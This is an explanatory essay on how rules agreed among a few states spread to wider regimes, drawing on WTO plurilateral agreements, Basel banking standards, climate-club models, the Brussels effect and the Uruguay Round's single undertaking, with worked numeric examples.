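# How rules agreed among a few states spread to wider regimes, and when they do not

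## What it means for a rule to spread from a few states to many

International rules often begin when a few governments, or their regulators, agree how they will treat banks, imports or personal data and hope that other states will later adopt the same rule. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) reports that by 2005 regulators in more than 120 countries were applying Basel I, a 1988 standard on how much capital banks must hold, which a committee from the world's largest financial centres had written mainly for its own members. But other states sometimes refuse. In October 2026 some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade treaties, were still keeping an agreement on electronic commerce among 67 fellow members out of the WTO's rulebook, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule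 is 'overloaded'* (2026) reported.

The difference between those two outcomes matters because it is hard to get every state to agree at once. WTO members have been deadlocked over agriculture for almost two decades, and a number of governments have turned to smaller agreements in the hope of avoiding such deadlocks. According to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), these governments still want rules for the whole membership eventually, and treat a deal among the willing as a way to build confidence first. If the wider deal never comes, the result may be fragmentation, in which groups of states hold incompatible rules on the same subject and a firm that sells in several groups has to satisfy each set of rules. Safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face the same uncertainty. If a few states adopt such rules,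 others may follow or write rival ones.

### Whom a rule binds

A multilateral rule binds every member of a large body. Three of the four annexes to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1994) bind all WTO members. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) counted 166 member countries and customs territories, which account for 98% of global trade.

A plurilateral agreement binds only the states that sign it. The Agreement on Government Procurement, under which governments open their purchasing to one another's firms, has 21 parties, counting the EU and its 27 member states as one, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement*. The WTO treaty lists agreements of this kind in Annex 4, and they create no obligations or rights for members that have not accepted them.

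In practice, trade officials use "regional agreement" to mean a trade deal that a limited group negotiates outside the WTO's own annexes, and the parties need not be neighbours. When the WTO's committee on regional agreements met in October 2026, the new agreements on its list included pacts between Israel and Viet Nam and between the United Kingdom and India (WTO, *Members review regional trade agreements, confirm meeting frequency, adopt annual report*, 2026).

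All such deals must coexist with most-favoured-nation treatment, the duty of every WTO member to give each fellow member the best treatment it gives any trading partner. If Canada lowers its general tariff on shoes from Brazil, it owes the same tariff to shoes from every other member. The WTO (1996) presents the duty as a protection for countries with little bargaining power, which get the best available terms without having to bargain for them. WTO rules allow regional agreements to depart from it under certain conditions. Plurilateral agreements have handled it in different ways. The parties to the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 cut tariffs on computers and similar goods for all WTO members, whether or not they had signed. The parties to the procurement agreement keep its benefits to themselves, which Annex 4 permits. This makes a large difference to an outsider deciding whether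 to sign, because an outsider to the Information Technology Agreement already received the lower tariffs.

Article X:9 of the WTO treaty allows ministers to add an agreement to Annex 4 "exclusively by consensus". Under a footnote to Article IX, a body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. No member has to vote yes, and an absent member cannot block the decision. For most decisions, the treaty provides for a majority vote when consensus fails, although in practice members do not hold one. It provides no such vote for adding an agreement to Annex 4.

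The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which is meant to make it easier for foreign investors to deal with national bureaucracies, has 131 participants, or 79% of the WTO's members. They have proposed adding it to Annex 4 of the WTO Agreement twelve times and failed each time, at least once because India alone objected, as Trade β Blog recounts. At the ministerial conference in March 2026, 165 of the 166 members reportedly supported adding it (Junio 2026, *MC14 in Yaoundé*), but it was not added. India argues that agreements among subsets of members damage a system built for all of them, and that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate.

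*Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026), a note for the South Centre, a research body of developing countries, examines whether the majority could change the rule instead. Ministers may send an amendment to the members by a two-thirds vote, but an amendment to the consensus rule or to Article X:9 takes effect only when every member has accepted it. Ministers may also adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty by a three-fourths majority, but the treaty forbids using this power to undermine the amendment rules. So a member that can block an agreement can also block the removal of its power to block. The majority can still run the agreement outside the WTO without anyone's permission, but this raises the question of how far WTO staff and committees may help.

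Accession, or joining an existing agreement on terms its members accept, is easier in one respect, because Article XII of the treaty lets two-thirds of the members approve a newcomer's terms. The newcomer takes on the multilateral agreements as a package. Ethiopia is now going through this process. The WTO (2026) reported that Ethiopia's working party held its eighth meeting in November 2026 to review the country's bilateral talks on market access and the reform of its trade laws, and that members told Ethiopia more work was needed. The treaty sets no common procedure for joining plurilateral agreements, and each has its own rules on who may join.

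The treaties discussed so far legally bind the states that ratify them. Soft law consists of standards that have no legal force but that states or firms are expected to follow. Basel I is an example, since countries outside the committee had no formal duty to apply it. Another is the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership, a 19-nation group without binding rules, which Peru joined in July 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Peru Joins 19-Nation Digital Trade Pact, No Binding Rules*). Soft law is no worse than treaties as a way of reaching many states, because a government that risks nothing in court by signing up has one less reason to refuse. However, it also has one less reason to comply.

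### Five routes

Rules that began in a small group have reached other states in five main ways:

- Absorption into a larger treaty system: a text that a minority signed becomes part of a treaty that all members must accept, as happened in 1995 to most of the codes from the Tokyo Round, a set of trade negotiations in the 1970s.
- Voluntary adoption under market pressure: outsiders write the rule into their own law because banks, investors or trading partners reward them for it, as with Basel I.
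- Accession: outsiders join the agreement itself, as Costa Rica did in September 2026 when it became the fifth party to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA).
- Copying of text: states put the same clauses into other agreements or into national law without joining the original.
- Mutual recognition: each side accepts the other's tests, certificates or rules as good enough, so that a product with a certificate from one country can go on sale in the other.

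A rule can spread in more than one of these ways. States have joined the procurement agreement by accession, but according to Corvaglia and Shingal's *Government Procurement in Twenty-First Century PTAs*, bilateral and regional trade deals have done more to spread procurement rules to states outside it. A PTA, or preferential trade agreement, gives its parties better terms than others get.

The routes differ most in whose consent they need. Absorption into the WTO requires every member to agree, or at least none to object. Accession requires the consent of the existing parties and the applicant. Copying requires only the consent of the states that do the copying, and voluntary adoption requires only one government's. This probably helps explain why a bank standard could spread to more than 120 countries while trade agreements with far more committed sponsors have stalled. But the two also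 differ in subject and legal weight, so the comparison is not conclusive.

An applicant may also decide against joining. Costa Rica joined DEPA, as Murillo (2026) reported in *País se incorpora al Acuerdo de Asociación de Economía Digital*. Less than two months later, it turned down the trans-Pacific trade agreement that the United Kingdom had recently joined. Urías (2026) explained in *Claves para entender el motivo por el que Costa Rica rechazó adherirse* that nearly all Costa Rican exports already moved under existing treaties and that the presidency saw few real benefits in another one.

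### How to tell how far a rule has spread

The spread of a rule is usually measured by counting the states that have joined, but their share of the total can be calculated by membership or by trade. In 2020 a group of WTO members set up a stand-in for the WTO's appeals court, which can no longer hear cases, and opened it to any member that wanted to join. *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the group to 62 members, with 60.4% of world trade. Those 62 are a little over a third of the WTO's membership. Which share matters depends on the purpose of the rule. The share of trade is the better guide for a rule meant to protect exporters, but if a single outsider can defeat a rule, both shares may make it look more effective than it is.

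A count of the states that have adopted a rule also doesn't show how much of it each one adopted. Jones and Zeitz used a survey of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee and a breakdown of Basel II, the 2004 successor to Basel I, into ten main components. By 2015, 71 of these jurisdictions had put at least one component in place, but the average was about 3.5 out of ten. For Basel III, the version that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the average was about 1.3 out of eight.

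To judge how faithfully a state carried out the parts of a rule it took, we need to separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Adoption is the announcement, when a government signs or a regulator declares that it will follow a standard. Implementation is writing the rule into national law or regulation. Compliance is behaviour, including that of the firms the rule covers and the officials who are supposed to check on them.

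A state may complete one step without completing the next. Switzerland participates in the e-commerce agreement, but its government opened a domestic consultation on the text only in October 2026 and will take comments until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, in *WTO*), so it would be premature to count Switzerland as applying the agreement. The gap between law and behaviour is harder to see. Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about compliance because, in earlier studies they cite, national banking rules matched the international standard while banks and supervisors behaved differently. Their figures, which they describe sometimes as adoption and sometimes as implementation, cover rules that regulators reported putting in place.

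States sometimes change a rule to make it work at home rather than to evade it. The Basel Committee wrote its standards with large international banks and deep financial markets in mind, so regulators in poorer countries often have to recalibrate them to suit local conditions. A state that rewrites a rule to suit its own banks may serve the rule's purpose better than one that copies it word for word and cannot enforce it. This makes faithfulness the hardest thing to measure, because it requires judging what the rule was for.

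Legal force, the last of the four measures, can increase or decrease as a rule spreads. A soft standard becomes binding on banks once a national regulator writes it into regulation, as happened with Basel I, which was not binding between states. A signed treaty, on the other hand, may have no legal force for years. Junio notes that the e-commerce agreement needs 45 ratifications to take effect, and that the investment agreement is harder to enforce because it is excluded from the WTO's legal structure.

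The four measures often give different results. The procurement agreement has few members but strong legal force. Many states adopted Basel II, but each outsider took only a small part of it. People who say that a rule "went global" have usually looked at only one measure, most often the number of states.

### The selection problem

Well-known cases are a biased sample, however carefully they are measured. People write histories of agreements that grew, while agreements that a few states signed and then let lapse leave little record.

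The Tokyo Round codes are the standard example of minority rules that became universal. Most of them did, but the four on civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and bovine meat stayed plurilateral when the WTO opened in 1995, according to the WTO's introductory page *Plurilaterals*. The dairy and meat agreements ended in 1997. The current list in Annex 4 includes only the aircraft and procurement agreements, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that plurilateral agreements in the WTO last.

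Counting only famous agreements can greatly exaggerate how often rules spread. Suppose ten small-group agreements are famous and eight of them spread widely, an apparent success rate of 80%. If another forty lapsed without anyone writing about them, the true rate is eight in fifty, or 16%. Nobody knows how many actual agreements lapsed this way. In trade there isn't even a complete list of agreements. The WTO reported that in October 2026 the chair of its committee on regional agreements pointed to a "considerable number" that governments had never notified.

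Surveys have a similar problem, but with them we can at least work out the direction of the error. The survey behind the Basel figures was voluntary, and Jones and Zeitz suspect that regulators who had applied the standards were more likely to answer it. If so, true take-up was probably lower than the figures suggest. This does not undermine their conclusion that take-up was patchy, because correcting for the bias would only lower the estimate. The bias in case histories favours the claim that small-group rules tend to spread, so that claim cannot be defended in the same way.

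A rule that has not spread yet may still do so. The Tokyo Round codes had few signatories in 1990, but five years later most of them bound every WTO member. Some of the agreements that look stuck in 2026 may be at the same stage, and outside observers cannot tell which ones. A handful of cases can show that a small group's rule can spread, and at what stages rules have stalled, but not how likely the next one is to spread.

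## Why small groups go first, and what makes others join or stay out

Case histories cannot show how often a small group's rule spreads, but models of bargaining between states can show what would make it spread. Most of these models compare an agreement's breadth, the number of states it covers, with its depth, how much it requires them to change. Diplomats and scholars have often assumed that more of one means less of the other. If so, it makes sense for governments to begin with a few like-minded partners.

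### Starting with the most willing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, noticed that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have, and argued that this can be a deliberate strategy. In their model, a group that admits states in order of their willingness to cooperate ends up with a deeper agreement than one that starts with everyone.

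The model assumes that states can be ranked by how strict a rule they want. Members choose the rule by a two-thirds vote, the same rule applies to all of them, and the existing members decide who may join and when.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the first step of the argument with eleven states that share a polluted sea and, for simplicity, decide by bare majority vote. The states are numbered in order from state 1, which wants the strictest limit on pollution, to state 11, which wants the laxest. If all eleven join at the start, they choose the limit that state 6 prefers, because state 6 is in the middle. If states 1 to 5 start alone, they choose state 3's much stricter limit.

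The second step explains why the limit does not slide back to state 6's level as the others join. Suppose the states' preferences are evenly spaced and members can change the limit only by a two-thirds vote. When state 6 joins, three of the six members want a laxer limit than state 3's, but they need four votes. They are still one vote short after states 7 and 8 join. They reach two-thirds when state 9 joins, but only with state 4's vote, and state 4 will not vote for a limit as lax as the one state 5 wants. States 10 and 11 do not bring enough votes to loosen it further. With all eleven states as members, the limit is stricter than it would have been if they had started together.

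Downs and his co-authors took their evidence from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The EU's forerunner began in the 1950s with six states and left out others that wanted less economic integration. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, take this evidence to suggest that gradual growth explains the depth of the EU and of some of the environmental bodies. However, the effect of the order of admission is hard to separate from that of the founders' character. Six governments unusually keen on integration might have built a deep union however they treated later applicants, and there is no EU that started with fifteen members to compare it with.

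### When breadth does not cost depth

Gilligan objects that the trade-off arises only if every member must follow the same rule. A reluctant state wants to keep its own pollution high but does not want its neighbours to pollute more, so the committed states would gain nothing by loosening their own limits to attract it. They can let it promise a smaller cut and keep their own limits unchanged.

He works this out for five states that bargain over a treaty. Without one, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2, for a total of 6. If all five sign, the total falls to about 2.2. If the four could commit to leaving the fifth out, the total would be about 3.5, and the four together would emit about 1.5 units, compared with 0.8 in the wider treaty. Adding the reluctant state makes the others cut more because its cut, although proportionally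 the smallest, makes further cuts worthwhile for them.

Some large agreements do not set the same limit for every member. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, let each country keep its own tariff levels, and its founders invited many states, including very protectionist ones such as India. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also set no single level of emissions. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals.

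The trade-off remains where members must share one policy. A monetary union has a single money supply, so admitting a government that tolerates high inflation affects all the others. This helps explain why European governments debated whether a "hard core" should adopt the common currency first. The European Community's common external tariff likewise forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated.

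Gilligan's model leaves out free riding, a limitation he acknowledges. It assumes that any invited state can stop the treaty by refusing to sign, so no state can stay outside and enjoy the others' cuts. Yet by his figures, the fifth state would do better if the other four signed without it. So a broad agreement need not be shallow, but a group may still be unable to get the reluctant states to sign.

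Stone and colleagues model a leading state that decides how much effort to demand, knowing that some countries will stay out if it demands too much. They do find a trade-off between breadth and depth. A very powerful leader settles for a small group that contributes a lot, while a weaker one builds a broader group that contributes less. But their model assumes that the leader demands the same effort from every contributor, the kind of assumption Gilligan criticises.

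Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, looked for the trade-off in data on GATT and the WTO. They measured depth by how much more two members traded with each other than one would expect from their other characteristics, and checked whether this bonus shrank as membership grew. GATT's bonus was about 20% in 1948, when it had ten members by their count, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once membership passed about sixty, around 1964. The WTO's bonus was about 48% in 1995, when it had 98 members by the same count, and had disappeared by about 2005, when it had 148.

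They attribute the decline to consensus, under which each new member could block new rules and, in GATT, rulings against itself. If they are right, an agreement that lets members set policies at different levels, as GATT did, can still lose depth when every entrant gets a veto.

The result is more reliable for the WTO than for GATT. When Bearce and colleagues used another standard method, which keeps pairs of countries that traded nothing, the WTO result held up but GATT showed no effect at any size. The WTO's membership also grew steadily over time, so something else may have weakened the effect of membership in the same years. They also note that earlier studies comparing different agreements at their founding found little sign of a trade-off between size and depth. The evidence therefore supports the idea that a group weakens as it adds vetoes more than it supports a general law that large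 agreements are shallow.

### Why public goods give weak reasons to join

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a stable climate. A state that stays out of an agreement to provide one gets nearly all the benefit and pays none of the cost, which economists call free-riding.

Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) shows how strong this incentive is. In his basic model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global damage from a ton of carbon. Ten countries of equal size would each set the price at a tenth of the efficient level.

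A small coalition has trouble growing because members of a larger one can do better by leaving. Suppose a unit of emission cuts anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts *a* units pays *a*²/2. A country on its own cuts 1 unit. In a coalition of *m* countries that maximises its members' joint welfare, each cuts *m* units, so each member gains *m*² from the coalition's cuts, pays *m*²/2, and is left with *m*²/2. If one member leaves, the others scale back to *m* − 1 units each, and the leaver ends up with (*m* − 1)² + 1/2.

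- With two members, staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1.5.
- With three, both are worth 4.5.
- With four, staying is worth 8 and leaving is worth 9.5.
- With ten, staying is worth 50 and leaving is worth 81.5.

The coalition is stable only with two or three members. Nordhaus finds the same for identical countries, however many there are. The incentive to leave grows with size because each member has to do more in a bigger coalition. He also simulated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, starting with the countries that had accepted binding targets and with no penalty for leaving. The coalition collapsed in every run.

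### Member benefits, penalties and market access

A club is a small group that adopts rules together and controls who may join. It can avoid this problem by keeping the benefits for its members, as the parties to the WTO's procurement agreement do. An outsider then has to weigh the burden of following the rules against benefits it can get only by joining.

Excluding free-riders is sometimes possible but laborious. Stone and colleagues argue that this is true of trade openness, because governments could negotiate each concession separately and withhold it from free-riders, but would need an enormous number of deals. Most-favoured-nation treatment saves that effort but lets some countries benefit without contributing.

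A club that cannot withhold its benefit from outsiders can penalise them in some other area. Nordhaus proposes a club whose members commit to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join and does not depend on how much carbon the goods contain.

His example is the United States deciding whether to join a club of high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton. With no tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, mostly because it can then charge outsiders the tariff.

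Nordhaus then simulated 44 versions of the club, with the world divided into fifteen regions. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or more brought in every region, and at $50 a 5% tariff brought in most of them. At $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, and with medium tariffs the average global carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. A higher carbon price makes joining more expensive, while the tariff for staying out remains the same, so at some point countries prefer to pay the tariff.

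The simulations assume that governments rewrite trade law to allow the tariff and that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus presents them as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warns about the danger to the trading system. Tarr's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club meant to avoid the legal difficulty. Its members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and put high tariffs on carbon-intensive goods from non-members.

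Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, drop the assumption that outsiders won't retaliate and let them raise their own trade taxes against the club. The club still works, but how well depends on who founds it. If the EU, the United States and China start it, every country joins at a carbon price of up to $89 a ton, and the club achieves 68% of the ideal cut in emissions. Without China, the highest workable price is $53. If the EU starts it alone, the club achieves 33% of the ideal cut. Taxing the carbon in imports without threatening tariffs achieves 3.4% of it.

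This is in tension with the advice to start with the most willing states, which may not be the ones whose markets outsiders depend on. Willing states with small economies can write a deep rule but have nothing to threaten or tempt others with. Adding a large but reluctant economy early may dilute the rule and still do more to spread it.

Clubs can also be criticised as unfair. Unger (2026), in a review of the climate-club literature, notes that proponents often see setting standards for the whole world as one of a club's functions. A few states would then make rules for everyone, and clubs could entrench inequalities between richer and poorer countries. Governments that had no say in a rule may also resist it even when they would benefit from joining, which could keep the rule from spreading.

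Access to a large market can spread a rule even without a club or a tariff. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A foreign firm that wants to sell in the EU must follow EU rules there. If making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it follows the EU rules everywhere. Microsoft did something like this in 2018, when it extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. Firms that already bear the cost of a rule may then ask their own governments to make it law, so that their domestic competitors must follow it too.

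Bradford lists five conditions for this. The market must be large, and its regulators must be both able to enforce rules and willing to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Firms must also find it impractical or expensive to treat the market separately. This last condition fails quite often. For example, a company can easily pay different wages in different countries, so a strict minimum wage in one does not lead it to raise wages in the others.

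### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten states are considering a common rule. Each member gains 1.5 for every other member, for instance from easier trade, and outsiders gain nothing. Adopting the rule costs the first state 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10. A state joins if it at least breaks even.

No state would start alone. The first would bear a cost of 1 and gain nothing, and if the second then joined, it would bear a cost of 2 and gain only 1.5. But if the three states with the lowest costs join together, each gains 3 from having two fellow members, which covers their costs of 1, 2 and 3. The fourth state then gains 4.5 at a cost of 4. The gain exceeds the cost by more for each later state, so the club grows to ten.

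Three states with costs of 8, 9 and 10 could not have founded the same club, because each would have received a benefit of only 3. So the most willing states need to go first, even though there is no vote here and nothing to dilute.

Now suppose that the last five states each face a cost of 12.

| Joiner | Gain on joining | Cost when costs run from 1 to 10 | Cost when the last five face 12 | Smallest penalty that makes it join in the second case |
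|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 5th | 6 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 6th | 7.5 | 6 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 9 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| 8th | 10.5 | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 9th | 12 | 9 | 12 | none |
| 10th | 13.5 | 10 | 12 | none |

The club stops growing at five members, because the sixth state would gain 7.5 from joining, at a cost of 12. If members impose a penalty of at least 4.5 on every outsider, the sixth state joins, and all the others follow. The members can then end the penalty, because each of the last five states to join has nine fellow members and gains 13.5, more than its cost.

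The five holdouts would also do better inside than outside if they all joined at once, even without a penalty. They stay out because none of them wants to be first, so a negotiated joint entry could replace the threat. This would not work if the benefit were a public good, because outsiders would receive the 1.5 per member anyway. Joining would then bring only the cost, and no state would join, however large the group was.

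The example assumes that existing members always welcome newcomers. In trade this is often untrue.

### Building blocks or stumbling blocks

In the early 1990s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade deals would be "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for free trade among all countries. He came to think they were mostly stumbling blocks, because they divert trade from the cheapest producer to one with preferential access, entangle firms in rules about where a product comes from, and take up negotiators' time. By 2008 he was comparing them to termites in the trading system.

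Richard Baldwin, also a trade economist, gave a more optimistic account in his "domino theory" of 1993. When a bloc deepens or grows, exporters outside it lose sales to rivals inside, and they lobby their governments to join. Each country that joins makes exclusion more costly for those still outside, so more exporters lobby and more countries apply. Baldwin used this theory to explain why several Nordic countries that had stayed out of the European Community for decades applied around 1990, after the Community launched its single market.

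The domino theory explains why outsiders want to join, but the members must also agree to admit them. A member that profits from others' exclusion has a reason to keep the group small. Stone and colleagues give the example of Mexico, which had privileged access to the United States and Canada and stood to lose that privilege if a planned free trade area covered all of the Americas.

Studies of actual tariffs have produced mixed results. Nuno Limão (2006) found that in the last GATT negotiations, which ended in 1994, the United States cut its general tariffs less on goods it already imported from preferential partners. Karacaovali and Limão (2008) found the same for the EU. But Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), who followed ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001, found that a country that gave its partners a larger tariff preference on a product tended to cut its tariff for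 outsiders too. This did not hold for customs unions, whose members share one external tariff.

These findings are compatible. Limão argues that the United States and the EU granted preferences partly in return for cooperation on matters other than trade, and that a general tariff cut would have made those preferences worth less. The Latin American countries began with higher tariffs, so buying from a favoured partner instead of a cheaper outsider cost them more, and cutting the general tariff reduced that cost. Whether a regional deal helps or hinders a wider one therefore probably depends on what its members get from it.

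The direction of causation is also unclear. Bearce and colleagues reverse Bhagwati's argument, suggesting that states signed regional deals because the WTO had become too large to deliver what they wanted. In their main estimates, regional deals raised trade by much more than GATT or WTO membership did. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) ask whether the present state of the trading system is an "efficient institutional handoff" from the WTO. If it is, the growth of smaller deals is not in itself a sign of failure.

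### How lock-in arises

Lock-in means that a rule persists because switching away from it has become difficult, whether or not it is still the best rule. Once a government has passed laws and trained inspectors, and its firms have redesigned their products, adopting a different rule means paying for all this again. If a rule is valuable because others follow it, no state wants to be the only one to leave. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when each adoption of a technology makes the next one more attractive, a small early lead can decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one.

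Voting rules can have a similar effect. The two-thirds requirement that makes it harder for laxer newcomers to weaken a strict rule also makes it harder to correct any mistakes the founders made.

Lock-in helps a small group keep its members, but it can also keep two groups apart. In the second case, the club stopped at five of the ten states, and each of the other five faces a cost of 12 to join. If the club does not try to recruit them, they might write their own rule at a cost of 5 each. Each would gain 6 from its four partners and be left with 1, slightly less than the 1.5 it would have had if all five had joined the first club. Once they have spent the 5, keeping their own rule is worth 6 to each, while switching would bring 13.5 at a fresh cost of 12, leaving 1.5. They therefore stay, although both groups would have preferred a single club at the beginning.

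The first five states would still gain 7.5 each from a merger, 37.5 in total, and the other five would lose 4.5 each, 22.5 in total. The first group could therefore pay the second to switch and still come out ahead, if the ten can agree how to divide the surplus. Nordhaus doubts that such agreements hold. If three regions split 300 equally and a majority can change the split, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A majority can then change any new division in the same way.

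## How trade codes signed by a minority became binding on every WTO member

In the Tokyo Round, the GATT negotiations of 1973 to 1979, governments that had already cut many tariffs turned to other obstacles to trade, such as subsidies and customs procedures. They wrote nine agreements, usually called codes, and let each GATT member sign all, some or none of them.

| Code | What it regulated | What happened in 1995 |
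|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Extra duties on subsidised imports, and to some extent the subsidies | Became binding on all WTO members |
| Anti-dumping | Extra duties on imports sold abroad for less than at home | Became binding on all |
| Customs valuation | How officials work out the value on which they charge duty | Became binding on all |
| Technical barriers | Product standards and testing | Became binding on all |
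| Import licensing | Procedures for import permits | Became binding on all |
| Government procurement | Foreign firms' access to public contracts | Stayed plurilateral, still in force |
| Civil aircraft | Duties on aircraft and parts | Stayed plurilateral, still in force |
| Dairy products | Trade in dairy products | Stayed plurilateral, ended in 1997 |
| Bovine meat | Trade in beef and cattle | Stayed plurilateral, ended in 1997 |

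By the WTO's count, 102 countries took part in the Tokyo Round. By 24 May 1979, six weeks after the texts opened for signature, 25 had signed, nine of them as members of the European Community. Argentina was the only signatory from Latin America, Japan was the only one from Asia, and no African country had signed. More countries signed later, but *Single Undertaking* (Patel, 2003), a critical history written for the South Centre, reports that some states, mainly developed ones, joined every code, while others joined one or two and many joined none.

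Patel explains why so many developing countries stayed out. The subsidies code set detailed rules on how a country could penalise subsidised imports but put few limits on subsidies themselves, especially in farming. The major traders had worked out the texts among themselves and offered them to everyone else to take or leave. The round also did little about the barriers that mattered most to poorer exporters, such as quotas on textiles and clothing.

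Ria Kemper, in a World Bank paper on the round's results, thought these countries were making a mistake. Non-signatories would have no part in the committees that managed the codes, and the improved rules would apply only between signatories. The WTO notes in its record of GATT cases that only signatories could bring disputes under a code. Despite these drawbacks, a country that stayed out kept all its existing rights under GATT.

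### From a menu to a single package

In 1986 ministers launched the next round of talks at Punta del Este in Uruguay. Their declaration described the launch, conduct and implementation of the negotiations as "parts of a single undertaking". At the time, many governments did not take this to mean that every country would have to accept every result. In February 1987 India's ambassador said the phrase was a political commitment to start and finish the talks together, under one supervising committee. On this reading, ministers would decide on goods and services at two separate meetings, and no country would have to accept every decision on goods.

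Governments had different reasons for supporting a single package. Patel writes that the European Community proposed it to protect its position on agriculture, since it could refuse the whole package if it disliked one part. Latin American farm exporters wanted to stop richer countries from closing a deal without them. They did so in Brussels in 1990 by rejecting a compromise that offered too little on agriculture.

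*Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) gives several accounts of how members came to be required to accept all the agreements. In one, American negotiators turned to this requirement in 1990 to avoid the fragmentation and free-riding that had followed the Tokyo Round. In another, it became prominent only in 1991, when negotiators planned a single system for settling disputes over goods, services and intellectual property and concluded that the agreements also needed a common institution. Both may be partly true.

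The conversion of the codes then took four steps:

1. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, issued a complete draft of the results and said that no part of it counted as agreed until the whole package was agreed.
2. Negotiators could change the draft only by consensus. Normally a country that disliked a text could block it, but now any country could block a change to it. According to Patel, the only changes that got through were those the major industrial countries had agreed.
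3. Governments adopted the final text in December 1993 and ministers signed it in Marrakesh in April 1994. It offered the treaty creating the WTO for acceptance "as a whole". Wolfe counts 17 trade agreements in the annexes that came with it, including revised versions of the Tokyo Round codes. Members could not opt out of individual provisions through reservations.
4. The United States and the European Community prepared to leave the old GATT, so that countries that rejected the package could not rely on it.

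The codes that became binding on every WTO member differed somewhat from those the minority had signed. Uruguay Round negotiators had rewritten them, and countries that had refused the originals had some say in the revision, at least until 1991.

### Why refusing was worse than signing

The fourth step mattered most because a government that disliked the new rules could otherwise have tried to avoid them by remaining under the 1947 agreement, which entitled it to most-favoured-nation treatment from the United States and the Community.

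To prevent this, negotiators made the WTO's version of GATT legally separate from the 1947 treaty. The United States and the Community could join the WTO and withdraw from the old agreement, ending their obligations under it to any country that did not join.

A country that sold shirts to the United States at a general tariff of 15% would lose its right to that rate if it rejected the package, and could then face a tariff of 45%. Its government might prefer the old GATT to the WTO and still sign, because the old GATT would be of little use without its two largest markets. The climate tariff that Nordhaus proposed would put similar pressure on outsiders, but his club would have to impose a new penalty, whereas the United States and the Community only had to stop honouring an existing commitment.

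*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003), a study of consensus in GATT and the WTO, distinguishes two kinds of bargaining. When governments bargain within the rules, consensus tends to leave everyone better off by roughly similar amounts. When powerful states use leverage from outside the rules, the outcome can be lopsided, and some countries may end up worse off even though none formally objected. The end of the Uruguay Round looks much more like the second kind.

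The method worked, as all the members of the old GATT took on the larger set of obligations. The WTO's *Accession in Perspective* counts 128 original members. Ten years later, Pauwelyn's *The Transformation of World Trade* (2005) reported that all but two of more than thirty WTO agreements bound all 148 members.

This doesn't mean that all of them gained compared with the old GATT, because they could no longer choose to stay under it. Wolfe puts more weight on the bargaining. He points out that the Americans, who began by demanding an end to farm subsidies, also fell short of their aims, and that every government eventually decided the offer was good enough. This is fair, but whether a government finds an offer good enough depends on what happens if it refuses.

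### What developing countries paid and what they got

Developing countries objected to both how the deal was made and what it contained. Patel says that between the 1991 draft and its adoption they became little more than "interested spectators" while the major traders settled the remaining questions, including the creation of the WTO. Many had also opposed putting services, investment and intellectual property on the agenda, and they now had obligations in all three.

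The five codes also created administrative work. A government that had never applied the customs valuation code had to change its customs law and train officials to start from the invoice price instead of an official price list. It also had to meet procedural requirements for anti-dumping cases, subsidy cases and import permits, often with a small trade ministry. Developing countries received transition periods, but Patel notes that the promises of technical assistance were not binding.

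As the transition periods ran out, many of these governments asked for a review of the existing agreements before any new round. In 1984 they had similarly asked rich countries to carry out their earlier promises before the Uruguay Round began. In Doha in 2001, ministers adopted a separate decision on implementation problems and launched a new round, again as a single undertaking. The economist Gerald Helleiner had argued the year before that the WTO should abandon that approach and let members join or leave particular agreements.

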